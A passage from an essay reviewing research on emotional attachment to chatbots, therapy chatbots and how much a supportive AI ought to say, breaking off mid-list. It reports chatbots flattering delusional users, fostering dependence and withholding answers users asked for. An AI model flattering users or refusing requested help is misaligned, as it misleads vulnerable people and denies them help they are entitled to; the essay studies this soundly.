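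Each of these measures can rise without anyone coming to harm. If the user in the funeral example sent the letter the chatbot suggested and the sister wrote back, a questionnaire would still record the user's use of that suggestion as reliance. People may be sad when a month of daily conversations ends, as they might be at the end of an evening class, and feel fine a week later. Someone who would rather tell a chatbot about a bad day at work may still talk to a friend about a bereavement. An hour a day with a chatbot could replace an hour of television or an hour with other people, and the total time doesn't show which.

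*Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies. The review concluded that people form meaningful bonds with robots and chatbots, but that the studies do not show true attachment or a distinct addiction. Still, *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that some users grieve when an update changes their AI companion's personality.

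### Five versions of one AI

The best causal evidence comes from Kirk and colleagues, who randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to use one of five versions of the same AI for four weeks. The versions differed in relationship-seeking, or how much the AI presented itself as a companion. The most relationship-seeking version joked, professed emotions, claimed experiences of its own and showed interest in the user as a friend would. The least relationship-seeking version was cold and formal.

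To create the five versions, the researchers used a steering vector. As a language model processes a conversation, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the first to push the replies in a chosen direction:

new numbers = original numbers + λ × steering vector

The researchers trained the vector on thousands of pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and the other relationship-avoiding, so that adding it would make the first kind more likely and subtracting it would make the second kind more likely. They then applied it to Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, with λ set to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. At 0, the model behaves normally.

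Instructing the model to be warm or cold would have been simpler than steering it, but users can get a model to drop such an instruction. In a test with simulated users, requests to be less friendly lowered instructed models' relationship-seeking scores by about 4 points on a 10-point scale. Similar requests changed the steered model's score by less than a quarter of a point, though it was steered slightly more strongly than in the trial.

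Participants talked to their AI for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday. The researchers randomly assigned some to emotional and personal topics and the others to debates about UK policy. After each conversation, participants rated the AI from 0 to 100, and at the end of each week they rated statements such as "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week".

The table gives the differences in points on these scales. The first column of figures compares the two relationship-seeking versions with the two relationship-avoiding ones.

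| Rating (0–100) | Relationship-seeking compared with avoiding | Emotional topics compared with policy |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | +0.6 (not significant) |
| Likeable | +5.4 | +2.1 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | −4.3 |
| Separation distress | +6.0 | +1.9 (not significant) |
| Reliance | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 | +6.7 |
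| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.4 |

People became more attached to the warmer versions without finding them any more helpful. The estimate for helpfulness is fairly precise, so the warmer versions are unlikely to have an advantage of more than about 2.3 points. The effect on reliance is the weakest of the attachment results (p = 0.042).

The warmer versions also lost much of their appeal. People rated them 11 points more engaging than the colder ones after the first conversation, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Separation distress rose in every group over the month, and faster with the warmer versions, mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access. Kirk and colleagues regard this split between liking and wanting as an early sign of dependence.

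They also sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting had risen or fallen, and 23.4% wanted the AI more while liking it less. If the two trends were unrelated and each was as likely to rise as to fall, a quarter of people would fit this pattern by chance. Comparing versions of the AI is more informative. For every 20 people who used a relationship-seeking AI instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more person showed the pattern. When the relationship-seeking AI also discussed emotional topics, there was one more such person for every 12, compared with a cold AI that discussed policy.

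The relationship-seeking versions had no detectable effect on emotional health (a composite of depression, anxiety and well-being) or social health (loneliness and social connection), although they improved people's mood slightly more during each conversation. Warmth therefore increased attachment without any detectable lasting benefit. If the AI took the place of friendships, the study may have been too short for that to affect anyone's health.

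The topic did make a small difference. After a month, emotional health was 0.09 standard deviations lower among people who discussed emotional topics than among those who discussed policy. But the emotional conversations may not have harmed them. In a separate study, Kirk and colleagues had other people talk to the AI only once. A month later, those people's emotional health was about the same as the emotional-topics group's and worse than the policy group's. This comparison is less reliable because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to one study or the other.

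The topic also had about three times as much effect on reliance as the AI's warmth did. Part of this probably comes from the questions. One of the two reliance items asked whether people wished they could talk to the AI about problems or decisions between sessions, which fits a conversation about a career or a marriage much better than one about NHS reform. The AI in the policy debates also had instructions to argue for one side, which makes it an unusual comparison. But the gap in reliance widened from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth, which the wording of a question can't easily explain. Designers can make an AI less like a companion, but they can't and shouldn't stop people from talking to it about their troubles.

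Some participants had an AI that received summaries of their earlier conversations, while others had one that started afresh each day. This made no difference on most measures, even though most people whose AI received summaries noticed that it remembered them.

### More warmth or more words?

The paper's main text doesn't give the length of the replies at each value of λ. The warmer replies may also have been longer, since jokes and personal stories take up space, and a vector trained on pairs of replies can pick up any consistent difference between them, including length. If so, some of the 6-point effect on separation distress could come from the extra words.

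Reply length probably doesn't explain all of the differences in attachment. Attachment peaked at the moderately relationship-seeking setting of λ = 0.5 and was lower at λ = 1, where people seem to have found the AI's friendliness off-putting. If replies grew steadily longer as λ increased, the longest ones didn't produce the most attachment.

Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 language models released between 2023 and 2025 on how relationship-seeking they were. The median model from 2025 matched a λ of 0.28, not far below the peak. If the same curve applies to these models, making them somewhat more formal should reduce attachment. Pushing them well past the peak might also reduce it, but could make them more sycophantic. On a test of sycophancy, the model's score rose from 37% at a λ of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5.

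Relationship-seeking and length can vary independently. With the six words "I missed you. Tell me everything," an AI claims an emotion and invites the user to stay. The neutral long reply in the funeral example does neither in 87 words. The usual long reply is warm, but apart from "I'm so sorry" it doesn't mention the AI's own feelings or claim a bond. Cutting it to "That sounds hard" would remove 103 words but almost none of the relationship-seeking that Kirk and colleagues varied.

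### Choosing a listener

Kirk's trial had no human listener to compare with the AI, so it can't show whether the AI drew participants away from other people. Shi and colleagues came closer to testing this in two five-minute experiments. Participants first chose whether to describe an emotional experience to an AI or to another participant. The researchers then assigned them to one or the other at random, regardless of their choice. After the conversation, participants chose again for the next time they had something emotional to share.

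Among those who had talked to an AI, 70.1% chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The difference appeared whether people had originally wanted an AI or a human. Shi and colleagues conclude that these choices are path-dependent, meaning that each experience with one kind of listener makes people more likely to choose that kind again.

The counts of participants' choices suggest a less dramatic reading. Of the people assigned to an AI, 67.7% had chosen one at the start, so the share barely changed after the conversation. It changed more among people assigned to a human, falling from 62.2% to 45.5%. Only the second question described the human as a stranger, but that should have made the human option less attractive. Five minutes with a stranger seems to have increased people's preference for humans more than five minutes with an AI increased their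 preference for AI.

The AI wrote almost four times as many words per turn, so these experiments can't separate the effect of the kind of listener from the effect of how much it wrote. They do suggest that preferences can shift in either direction.

### A month with ChatGPT

Shi and colleagues' longer study, conducted with OpenAI, is harder to dismiss. For 28 days, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. On the first and last days, participants said whom they would choose for "venting/talking about personal issues". They could pick both an AI and a human, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

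| Assigned topic | Chose AI, day 1 | Chose AI, day 28 | Chose a human, day 1 | Chose a human, day 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% | 31.9% | 82.1% | 76.5% |

Because the researchers assigned the topics at random, the study is good evidence that discussing personal matters with ChatGPT makes people more willing to do it again. It also seems to make some of them less inclined to choose a human. But both findings come from survey answers, and nobody recorded whether participants called their friends less. The final sample was also less than half of the 2,539 people who enrolled. The researchers excluded people who used the chatbot too little or missed surveys or daily tasks, so people who disliked the conversations may be missing.

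To see which behaviours in the conversations were associated with the shift, Shi and colleagues had a language model label 13 of them, some by ChatGPT and some by the user. They then tested whether each one predicted people's final preference, adjusting for their initial preference and assigned topic. Validation by ChatGPT was the strongest predictor of choosing an AI. Each standard deviation of extra validation was associated with nearly double the odds of choosing an AI (odds ratio 1.98), equivalent to a 48% chance for someone who would otherwise have a 32% chance.

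Expressions of affection (1.80) and empathy (1.79) by ChatGPT also predicted choosing an AI. Inquiries into the user's personal information predicted neither an increase in choosing AI nor a decrease in choosing humans, but personal questions, which the researchers counted as a separate behaviour, did predict the shift. The result is therefore a poor basis for favouring a chatbot that asks questions and doesn't soothe, or for deciding which questions a chatbot can safely ask.

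The larger problem is that researchers didn't randomly assign how much validation people received. ChatGPT validates feelings when people express them, so people who express feelings more often tend to receive more validation. Sharing problems with ChatGPT predicted choosing an AI almost as strongly (1.91) as receiving validation did. Someone who liked the chatbot in the first week might have confided more in the second, received more validation as a result, and ended the month preferring an AI for reasons that had little to do with the validation. Adjusting for the initial preference doesn't solve this, because the person's attitude could have changed during the month. To isolate the effect, researchers would have to randomly assign some people a chatbot that validates less but is otherwise identical.

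### More time, more dependence

The same trial gave different results when researchers measured dependence more directly. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured emotional dependence on a scale from 1 to 5, which covers distress at separation from the chatbot and the feeling of needing it. It also measured problematic use, loneliness and how much people socialised. Most participants were barely dependent, with an average score of 1.45 after the first week.

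People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month more dependent, lonelier and less sociable, even after the analysis adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the required five minutes, and their daily averages ranged from 1 minute to almost 28. Longer use may have made people dependent, or growing dependence may have led them to use the chatbot more. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so the researchers couldn't attribute the overall changes in loneliness and socialising to ChatGPT.

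The effect of conversation topic depended on the measure. People assigned to personal topics shifted furthest towards preferring an AI, but they scored slightly lower on emotional dependence than people who could talk about anything. They were also slightly lonelier. These small differences disappeared among heavier users, so they aren't strong evidence that personal conversations protect against dependence. The results do show that someone can become more willing to confide in an AI without feeling that they need it.

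The trial also compared typing with two kinds of voice, one neutral and one more expressive and emotionally engaging. People with the expressive voice spent the most time talking, 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 minutes for those who typed. But after adjustment for time spent, they were less dependent than the people who typed. This seems to conflict with Kirk's finding that warmth increases attachment, but the adjustment makes the result hard to interpret. Because the voice encouraged people to talk longer, someone who typed for six minutes a day was probably a keener user than someone who spoke for six. Comparing the two could make the voice look safer than it is.

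### Do people who confide more do worse?

Both month-long trials paid volunteers to talk to an AI, and people who seek out companion apps may respond differently. SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026) describes a paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, led by Yutong Zhang, in which the companion users who disclosed the most to their chatbots had the lowest well-being. The association was strongest among people with the fewest humans to talk to.

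SmarterArticles takes this to mean that confiding in a machine leaves people worse off, but an association can't establish that. Someone going through a divorce has more to confide than someone having a good year, and is less happy whether or not they confide it. People with few friends may disclose more to a chatbot because nobody else is available. The finding is worrying because it identifies who depends most on these systems, but it doesn't show that discouraging disclosure would help them.

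Following people over time gives a better idea of whether loneliness or chatbot use comes first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) tracked more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. According to *do ai companions make loneliness worse?* (Moen, 2026), a page on an app company's website, greater use of social chatbots predicted more loneliness, and lonelier people turned to chatbots more. If so, the two may reinforce each other, though something else, such as losing a job, could be causing both.

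### The appeal of a patient listener

People might even confide more in a quieter AI. In Shi's experiments, people who chose an AI expected it to be less judgemental than a human, by 1.9 points on a 7-point scale, but not more supportive. An AI that offers no opinions keeps that advantage and may strengthen it, since it says little that anyone could take as a judgement.

ELIZA had the same appeal with far fewer resources. SmarterArticles' *Real Grief for Simulated Friends* (2026) adds that colleagues who knew exactly how the program worked confided in it too. In Jiang's experiment, people reportedly disclosed more to the chatbot that paused, though its instructions also differed. Colder chatbots don't seem to put people off much either. Across Kirk's five versions, people rated their comfort sharing personal thoughts at an average of 68 out of 100, and the warmer versions raised that by only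 2.5 points.

The colder versions also became more engaging over the month, by about 0.2 points per conversation, while the warmer ones became less engaging. An AI that doesn't act like a friend may therefore be easier to keep using for years. That could be good for users, but it undermines the assumption that people will tire of a restrained chatbot and go back to their friends.

People can confide more in a chatbot without becoming dependent on it. Someone who tells a chatbot something shameful for the first time may find it easier to tell a person next. But shorter replies may not reduce dependence, because they leave the user with more to say and a reason to send another message. If people respond to one-line replies by talking for longer, they will spend more time with the chatbot.

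### What to cut

The causal evidence concerns companion-like warmth, not brevity. It supports removing sentences in which an AI claims to have missed the user, describes a life it hasn't had or presents the conversation as a friendship. Kirk's results suggest that users would enjoy the conversations less at first, but that the AI would be just as helpful. The case for cutting validation is much weaker, both because it rests on a correlation and because validation may relieve the shame that keeps some people brooding.

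Removing the offers at the end of a reply is also reasonable, since they are designed to prolong conversations, but none of these trials tested it. None tested ending a conversation after a set time either. The association between daily use and dependence gives some reason to try a time limit, though a user cut off during a crisis could be worse off.

Some ways of reducing dependence require an AI to say more. Shi and colleagues suggest that a chatbot in an emotional conversation should encourage the user to reach out to other people. In the funeral example, it might ask, "Is there anyone in the family you could talk to about this?" That question makes the reply longer and more directive, so a rule favouring short, non-directive replies would exclude it. None of these studies tested whether such reminders work, and a user who has no one to call might find them painful.

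Researchers could test length and warmth together by repeating Kirk's trial with four groups. Two groups would use the relationship-seeking version and two the relationship-avoiding one, and one AI in each pair would be limited to 30 words per reply. Participants could answer the questions about separation distress and reliance, and also report each week how many times they had confided in another person. At the end of the month, researchers could withdraw the AI for two weeks and see whom people turned to instead.

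## Who is worse off when the AI holds back?

Some people seem to benefit when a chatbot leads them through a problem, and a few urgently need direction. They could be worse off if it gave less advice, though users lose nothing if the advice wasn't helping.

### A guided conversation after a breakup

The chatbot in *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, called overit, does almost the opposite of holding back. It takes the user through four stages in one conversation of about 20 minutes: it asks what happened, looks for a painful belief such as "I was abandoned because I am not enough", raises other explanations, and asks what has changed in the user's thinking. It can't move past the second stage until it has found such a belief.

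Each time the user writes, the program calls the language model twice. One call generates the reply, using instructions for the current stage only. The other checks whether the chatbot has challenged the belief and whether the user has expressed a new insight. The designers split the work partly because a model told to both validate and challenge tends to default to validating.

The researchers randomly assigned 121 British and American adults to this conversation and 133 to a control group that only filled in questionnaires. The table shows their average scores for distress about the breakup.

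| Group | Before | After 7 days | After about a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 35.3 | 26.6 | 26.0 |
| Questionnaires only | 36.0 | 32.2 | 29.0 |

After a week, the chatbot group had improved more (d = 0.70), so a randomly chosen user had about a 69% chance of having improved more than a randomly chosen control. By the one-month follow-up, that chance had fallen to 57% (d = 0.26). The chatbot's users hadn't relapsed, but the controls had kept recovering, which narrowed the gap. The conversation may have sped up a recovery that would have happened anyway, though feeling better several weeks sooner is still a benefit.

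A third of the participants didn't complete the questionnaire at seven days. Unlike the controls, the chatbot group also saw their distress converted into a "recovery score" out of 100, which could have affected their later answers.

The larger problem is that the controls had no conversation, so the benefit could have come from challenging beliefs, from telling the story of the breakup, or from getting any reply. Some evidence supports the first explanation. People in the chatbot group were 44 percentage points more likely to report a sudden insight right after the session, and these insights statistically accounted for about a third of the benefit. One participant realised they had been "carrying the blame" for their failed relationship. But the researchers didn't control who had an insight, and they say the next trial should ideally include a chatbot that reflects without challenging beliefs.

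The users asked for shorter replies and fewer questions at once, which is not the same as asking for less guidance. Some found the chatbot's challenges uncomfortable, while others valued them.

### Other chatbots that guide

Researchers at Dartmouth College trained Therabot on methods from cognitive behavioural therapy and other psychotherapy. According to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026), 106 people had unlimited access to it for four weeks, while 104 had none. All had depression or generalised anxiety disorder, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. Therabot's users reported average reductions of 51% in symptoms of depression, 31% in anxiety and 19% in concerns related to eating disorders.

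Those percentages compare users with their own starting point, so they include any improvement that would have happened without Therabot. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) confirms that Therabot did better than the control condition, which was a waiting list. The trial is good evidence that a guiding chatbot can be better than nothing, but it didn't test whether a quieter one would have done as well.

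Later results are more mixed. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) reports that access to a generative AI chatbot didn't reduce anxiety or depression in new and expectant mothers over a year. *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression* (Shroff, 2026) likewise reports no benefit. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed 299 adults who used a chatbot trained for mental health support. Their symptoms fell considerably on average, but 57% were in a group that didn't respond. The study had no control group, so it can't show how much the chatbot helped the rest.

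Reviews of many trials have found similar results. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* found a benefit for depression (d = 0.40, ten studies) but practically none for anxiety (d = 0.03, eight studies). *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, which covers adolescents and young adults, found that chatbots in general reduced depression, but the effect wasn't statistically significant for generative ones, which compose their own replies. Yesil (2026), in *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value*, describes a review that found a modest improvement, but the trials were too weak to show whether the AI caused it. Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, cite a meta-analysis of 18 trials that found no substantial benefit remained after three months.

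Two small trials compared a guiding chatbot with an ordinary one. In one, *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) assigned 44 adults to a chatbot that helps people find a small next step, 60 to ChatGPT and 43 to no chatbot. After three weeks, both chatbot groups had improved more than the controls on one of two depression scales (d = 0.47 and 0.44). Neither chatbot did better than the other on any measure. ChatGPT also gives plenty of advice, so the trial compared two kinds of guidance, and it was too small to rule out a moderate difference between them.

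In the other trial, *GenAI-DBT* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 45 students practised mindfulness. They kept up the practice in 71% of weeks with a chatbot that guided them through the skills, 42% with a general chatbot and 53% with a static web page. With about 15 people per group, this is only weak evidence that structure helps people keep practising.

None of these trials compares guidance with a minimal style. The closest comparison is a journaling study, *Breaking Negative Cycles*, in which Kim, Shim and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people to record voice journals for 15 days about a recurring regret or unfulfilled wish, and to plan what they would do differently. Ten received a single open-ended prompt, and the other ten were guided through five points at which they could change an emotional reaction, from avoiding the situation to calming down afterwards.

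The guided group carried out about one more plan every five days. They also made roughly twice as many plans (6.5 per planning session, compared with 3.3), so they had more to carry out. The groups didn't differ significantly in how much their coping or their control of emotions improved. If the result holds up in a larger study, the main effect of going without guidance may be that people act less. This would matter to the user whose sister isn't speaking to them, since a quarrel can last for years if nobody acts.

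A chatbot can also guide people while writing less. In *Structure Matters*, Elahimanesh, Mohammadkhani and colleagues (2026) gave 66 Farsi speakers one of three chatbots for eight days. The most structured one, which led people through the stages of a therapy, sent each person about 21 messages averaging 230 characters. An unguided version sent about 10 messages averaging 635 characters. The structured chatbot wrote about 23% less in total, and people found it more natural. The study didn't measure whether anyone's mental health improved.

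### People in danger

A reflection leaves the next step to the speaker. This is the wrong approach when the speaker is in immediate danger and may be unable to take that step alone.

Steenstra and colleagues drew on interviews with clinical and legal experts to set out what an AI should do in an acute crisis. It should assess the danger by asking about the person's intentions and access to means, try to reduce the immediate risk, give contact details for emergency services, and alert a human who can review the conversation. If someone writes that they don't intend to be alive tomorrow, the reply "You can't see a way to go on" may be accurate and kind, but it takes none of these steps.

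The same reasoning applies to abuse. If a user says that their partner has threatened them, reflecting that back doesn't establish whether they are safe at that moment or whether the partner can read their messages. In a medical emergency, even a good question can waste time. Someone with crushing chest pain needs to read "Call an ambulance now", which is directive but only four words long. The exception for people in danger therefore calls for the AI to be directive, but not necessarily to say more.

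Recent tests suggest that chatbots are much better at acknowledging distress than at responding to it properly. Suhas and colleagues gave four language models 250 scenarios from prolonged exposure, a form of exposure therapy for PTSD. The models scored between 0.91 and 1.00 for acknowledging what the patient said. But in the most severe scenarios, three of the four scored only 0.22 to 0.33 for therapeutically appropriate replies. A reflection does little more than acknowledge, so a system that relied on reflections could score well on acknowledgment and still fail to give an appropriate reply.

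However, many of the failures came from the models doing too much. They calmed patients who were supposed to stay with a traumatic memory, offered false reassurance, and inserted crisis contacts into controlled exercises. Three language models judged the replies, and the scenarios assumed a treatment that a therapist would normally supervise, so these results don't transfer directly to someone alone with a chatbot. Still, they are a reason not to treat every mention of death as an emergency, for example by giving a crisis line to a user who mentions their father's funeral.

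Simulations also give some idea of what happens when a patient gets no reply at all. Steenstra and colleagues had some simulated patients with alcohol problems read a self-help booklet instead of talking to an AI. There were 489 adverse outcomes, such as relapses, with the booklet, and between 217 and 362 with each of the four AI agents that were meant to help. Of those four, ChatGPT with almost no instructions did best, and ChatGPT with instructions to practise motivational interviewing, a counselling style that relies heavily on reflections, did worst. Gemini did much better with the same motivational interviewing instructions, so the style alone doesn't explain the result. Because a program predicted every relapse, such comparisons still need to be run with real people.

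Developers often leave crises out of their studies. Suhas and colleagues cite a review that found only 18% of studies of client-facing systems had a protocol for detecting acute risks such as self-harm. Even the Therabot team warns that generative AI can be dangerous to people in a crisis if no clinician oversees it.

People don't necessarily find directness intrusive. For *A Conditional Companion*, Purohit and Heuer (2026) interviewed 20 people in the UK who had mental health conditions and used chatbots for support. When one woman told ChatGPT she was feeling really low, it told her to call her GP. She described this as "actually very helpful".

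### People losing touch with reality

Suppose the user had instead written, "My sister has put something in my phone so she can hear my thoughts." A chatbot could reflect this accurately by replying, "You feel that she's listening to your thoughts." The chatbot hasn't agreed with the delusion, but it hasn't challenged it either, and someone who expects a chatbot to point out mistakes may take the reply as confirmation.

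Most of the evidence from real users concerns chatbots that did far worse than stay neutral. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Dupré, 2026) describes an analysis led by Jared Moore of Stanford University, which examined 391,562 messages from 19 people who said that using chatbots had harmed them psychologically. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, for example treating the user as a genius. The researchers chose these people because they reported harm, so the study can't show how common such conversations are. A neutral chatbot would probably have harmed these users less, but it might not have helped them.

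Steenstra and colleagues provide more direct evidence on reflection, though only from simulated patients. A clinician who reviewed the transcripts criticised one AI for "a lot of reflecting when there could have been some redirecting". In the simulation's record of private thoughts, one patient concluded, "This feels validating, but confirms my hopelessness."

Disagreeing isn't enough if the chatbot accepts the premise of the delusion. In another session, a simulated patient compared their depression to being trapped in a flooded mine. The Character.AI chatbot kept offering solutions to the problem inside the metaphor, debating how to feel along the walls. Each suggestion prompted the patient to describe a more hopeless mine, until they said there wasn't even a "me" left.

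For the message about the phone, a better reply might be: "That sounds frightening. I don't believe a phone can pick up thoughts. Is there someone you trust who could be with you tonight?" In 23 words, this validates the fear, disagrees once without starting an argument, and directs the user towards another person. None of these studies tested such a reply, so clinicians would need to work out the exact wording and test it in trials.

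### People who asked, and people with nobody else to ask

Most people who want guidance from a chatbot have asked a question and are neither in danger nor deluded. If the user in the funeral example adds "How do I start a letter to her?", the reply "You want to find the right words" doesn't help them start it.

Several people Purohit and Heuer interviewed used chatbots for structure. One man with depression and obsessive-compulsive disorder said that when he was overstressed, ChatGPT took him from "A to C", covering why he shouldn't worry, how to understand the stress and how to deal with it. Another liked asking for five things to do that week. When he was anxious about work, the chatbot suggested talking to his manager by asking whether he could.

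Some users had no better source of advice at the time. One woman in a family conflict faced a wait of at least four months for professional help and had nobody to talk to. Another had friends but didn't want to lean on them. A man whose father had cancer didn't want to burden him, so he asked ChatGPT every day how to stop worrying. For these people, the alternative to a chatbot's advice was no advice, but designers weighing its risks may be comparing it with advice from a good therapist.

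Even interviewees who wanted guidance often found long replies overwhelming, especially if they had anxiety or ADHD. They suggested shorter answers, visual material and regular check-ins with a fixed set of questions. Not everyone wanted solutions. One woman who had recently given birth went to ChatGPT "almost not to receive a fix or a solution" but to get her feelings out. A few reflections might have been enough for her.

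These accounts come from people who were still using chatbots for support, 16 of them at least once a day. People who had tried a chatbot and found its advice useless wouldn't have qualified for the interviews. The interviews can't show that the step-by-step plans worked, but they do show what some of the most regular users would lose if chatbots stopped giving them.

### Is it paternalistic to withhold an answer?

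Paternalism means overriding someone's choice for their own good. Suppose the user asks, for the tenth night in a row, what the sister might be thinking. The chatbot could offer some plausible guesses, or it could decline in the hope that the user will stop brooding.

One argument for declining is that people can want incompatible things. At two in the morning the user wants another theory, but the next day they may want to stop needing one. If autonomy means being able to run one's own life, an answer that feeds the user's brooding doesn't serve their autonomy, even though they asked for it freely. People are also unreliable judges of what helps them, as the ratings of sympathy in Nils and Rimé's experiment suggested.

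Purohit and Heuer's interviewees valued being able to steer the conversation, and one explained that he could reject a piece of advice and ask for another. The researchers call this an "illusion of control". In their view, the direction a distressed person chooses may not be useful. A therapist uses training and subtle cues to decide whether to stay with a subject or change it, and a language model has no such basis for deciding. They also worry that endlessly dissecting thoughts could leave people more caught up in them.

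The case against declining to give advice is that a company has decided, from a few messages and a theory about users in general, that an adult is better off without the answer they asked for. If the theory is wrong, the user is worse off, and no trial has shown that withholding advice makes people more independent. A client whose therapist never gives advice can ask why or find another therapist, but someone who receives "That sounds hard" from a chatbot may not realize that it had more to offer.

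One interviewee had much the same argument with his own counsellor, who wasn't happy that he was using a chatbot. He replied that it had helped "when I had nobody else" and that "it was my choice", and pointed out that he was also continuing with counselling and medication. In general, the interviewees wanted stronger safeguards but opposed a ban. Illinois has gone further than they would like by prohibiting the use of AI in therapy services.

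I think the point about grounding counts against withholding as much as for it. If a language model can't tell when a distressed person should change the subject, it probably can't tell when that person would be better off without an answer either.

A chatbot can avoid much of this dispute by asking, "Do you want my thoughts on this, or would you rather work it out here first?" It can then give advice to users who want it and hold back while the others work it out. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, getting the listener they wanted affected how people rated support. But this question offers a choice between styles of reply, not listeners, so its effect is unknown.

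Asking also works better ahead of time. The user could decide in the afternoon that they don't want to discuss the sister's motives after midnight, and ask the chatbot to remind them. If it did so at two in the morning, it would be following the user's own rule. The chatbot should still let them change their mind, because the sister might have called that evening.

A chatbot that agrees to give advice doesn't have to give the advice the user hopes for. It can help with the letter and still say that it doesn't know who was at fault. It also shouldn't always start by asking how the user prefers to be supported. Someone who has taken an overdose needs an ambulance before being asked that.

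## How could a system decide how much to say?

No trial has tested a complete rule for when a supportive chatbot should be brief. Designers would have to build one from smaller choices. The basis for those choices ranges from experiments with human listeners to guesswork.

### Asking first and starting small

The simplest method is to ask whether the user wants to be heard or helped. The chatbot would wait until the user had explained the problem, ask once, and remember the answer. It would skip the question if the user's message already answered it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, includes a similar question. When a user says they feel lonely tonight, the recommended reply ends, "What would help you most right now?"

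The effect of asking is still untested, and people don't always know what will help them. Too many questions also become a burden. Liu and Ishfaq (2026), in *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?*, interviewed 17 young American adults with mild to moderate symptoms of anxiety or depression. One woman said that before she could tell the AI about her situation, she had to train it by warning it which suggestions would upset her.

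A chatbot could also start with a short reply and expand when asked. Users of the breakup chatbot wanted shorter replies, as did some of the people Purohit and Heuer interviewed, but these preferences don't show that shorter replies help. A user may mistake the short reply for everything the chatbot has to offer. A "say more" button under each reply would prevent this without adding an offer to the text. The model should also write the short version as a reflection instead of trimming a long reply.

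### Is the user still talking?

A reply that would otherwise suit the user can interrupt them if they haven't finished their story. They may have more to say if their message breaks off mid-sentence, or if they mention a remark without saying what it was. The app can also hold its reply back when it detects that the user has started typing again.

Jiang and colleagues' pausing chatbot used a language model to sort each message into one of eight situations before replying. A direct question such as "What should I do?" got an immediate answer. If the user's account trailed off, the chatbot was meant to offer a few connecting words, such as "So...", and let the user continue. The experiment tested the chatbot as a whole, so it doesn't show how often the sorting was right. Qi's results with GPT-5.4 give some reason to doubt that the sorting was reliable.

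The system will sometimes guess wrong, so a designer has to decide which mistake is worse. Suppose interrupting someone is twice as bad as giving a very short reply to someone who has finished. If p is the probability that the user has more to say, staying brief is the better choice when:

2p > 1 − p, or p > 1/3

Nobody has measured the harm of derailing someone's story or of giving too little response to someone who has finished, and both harms probably differ between people. A reflection reduces both because it is short but responds specifically to what the person wrote.

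### When the same problem comes back

A chatbot with memory can detect that a user keeps returning to the same problem. One of the young men Liu and Ishfaq interviewed wanted this and imagined the AI telling him "you have been thinking like this for a couple of times".

The system could compare each new message with summaries of earlier ones and look for a new event, idea or plan. If it found none, it would stop reflecting and ask a question that invites the person to see the situation differently, which psychologists call reappraisal. This choice has stronger support than the others because reappraisal helped people in the film experiments and in an online chat. But none of these studies tested switching from listening to reappraisal after a set number of repetitions, so any number a designer picks is arbitrary.

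The system may also mistake slow progress for none. Someone telling a story for the fourth time may be working up to the part they have always left out. Or the system may correctly notice that a person is stuck, but then push too hard. In *Remembering Is Not Enough*, Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) simulated people who returned to a crisis they had already told an AI about. When they were stuck, 18% of the AI's advice came before they were ready for it, compared with 10% when they were recovering. So when a user repeats a story, the system should ask one question rather than give a list of steps. If the question leads nowhere, the experiment with separated adults suggests moving to something ordinary, such as what the user has to do tomorrow.

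One of Liu and Ishfaq's participants thought an AI should perhaps stop responding when she kept asking the same question. Most preferred it to step away gradually as their skills improved, which one man compared to taking the training wheels off a bicycle. These preferences are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers had told participants that the AI in the scenario would help them "need it less over time".

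### Ending a reply

A simple rule could remove closing questions that only prolong a conversation. The chatbot would end with a question only if the answer would change what it says next. This rule would allow "Are you safe tonight?" but not "Would you rather talk more about what happened at the funeral?" Deleting every closing question would remove the safety question too. Some users may take a reply without an offer to keep talking as a dismissal, at least until they get used to it.

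Suggesting human support can also become a formula. Telling someone to "reach out to friends or family" at the end of every reply is easy to ignore, and it is dangerous if they turn to a relative who is threatening them. Asking who the user has talked to and what happened would avoid some of these mistakes. Liu and Ishfaq's participants wanted practical help with conversations with other people, such as an outline of what to say or phrases they could adapt, but many didn't want to send the AI's text word for word. Helping with such a conversation may take a long reply, but it could reduce dependence more than a short reply that keeps the user talking to the chatbot, though nobody has tested this.

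### A conversation in six turns

A designer could combine these choices in a short written rule. The system goes down the list and uses the first instruction that applies:

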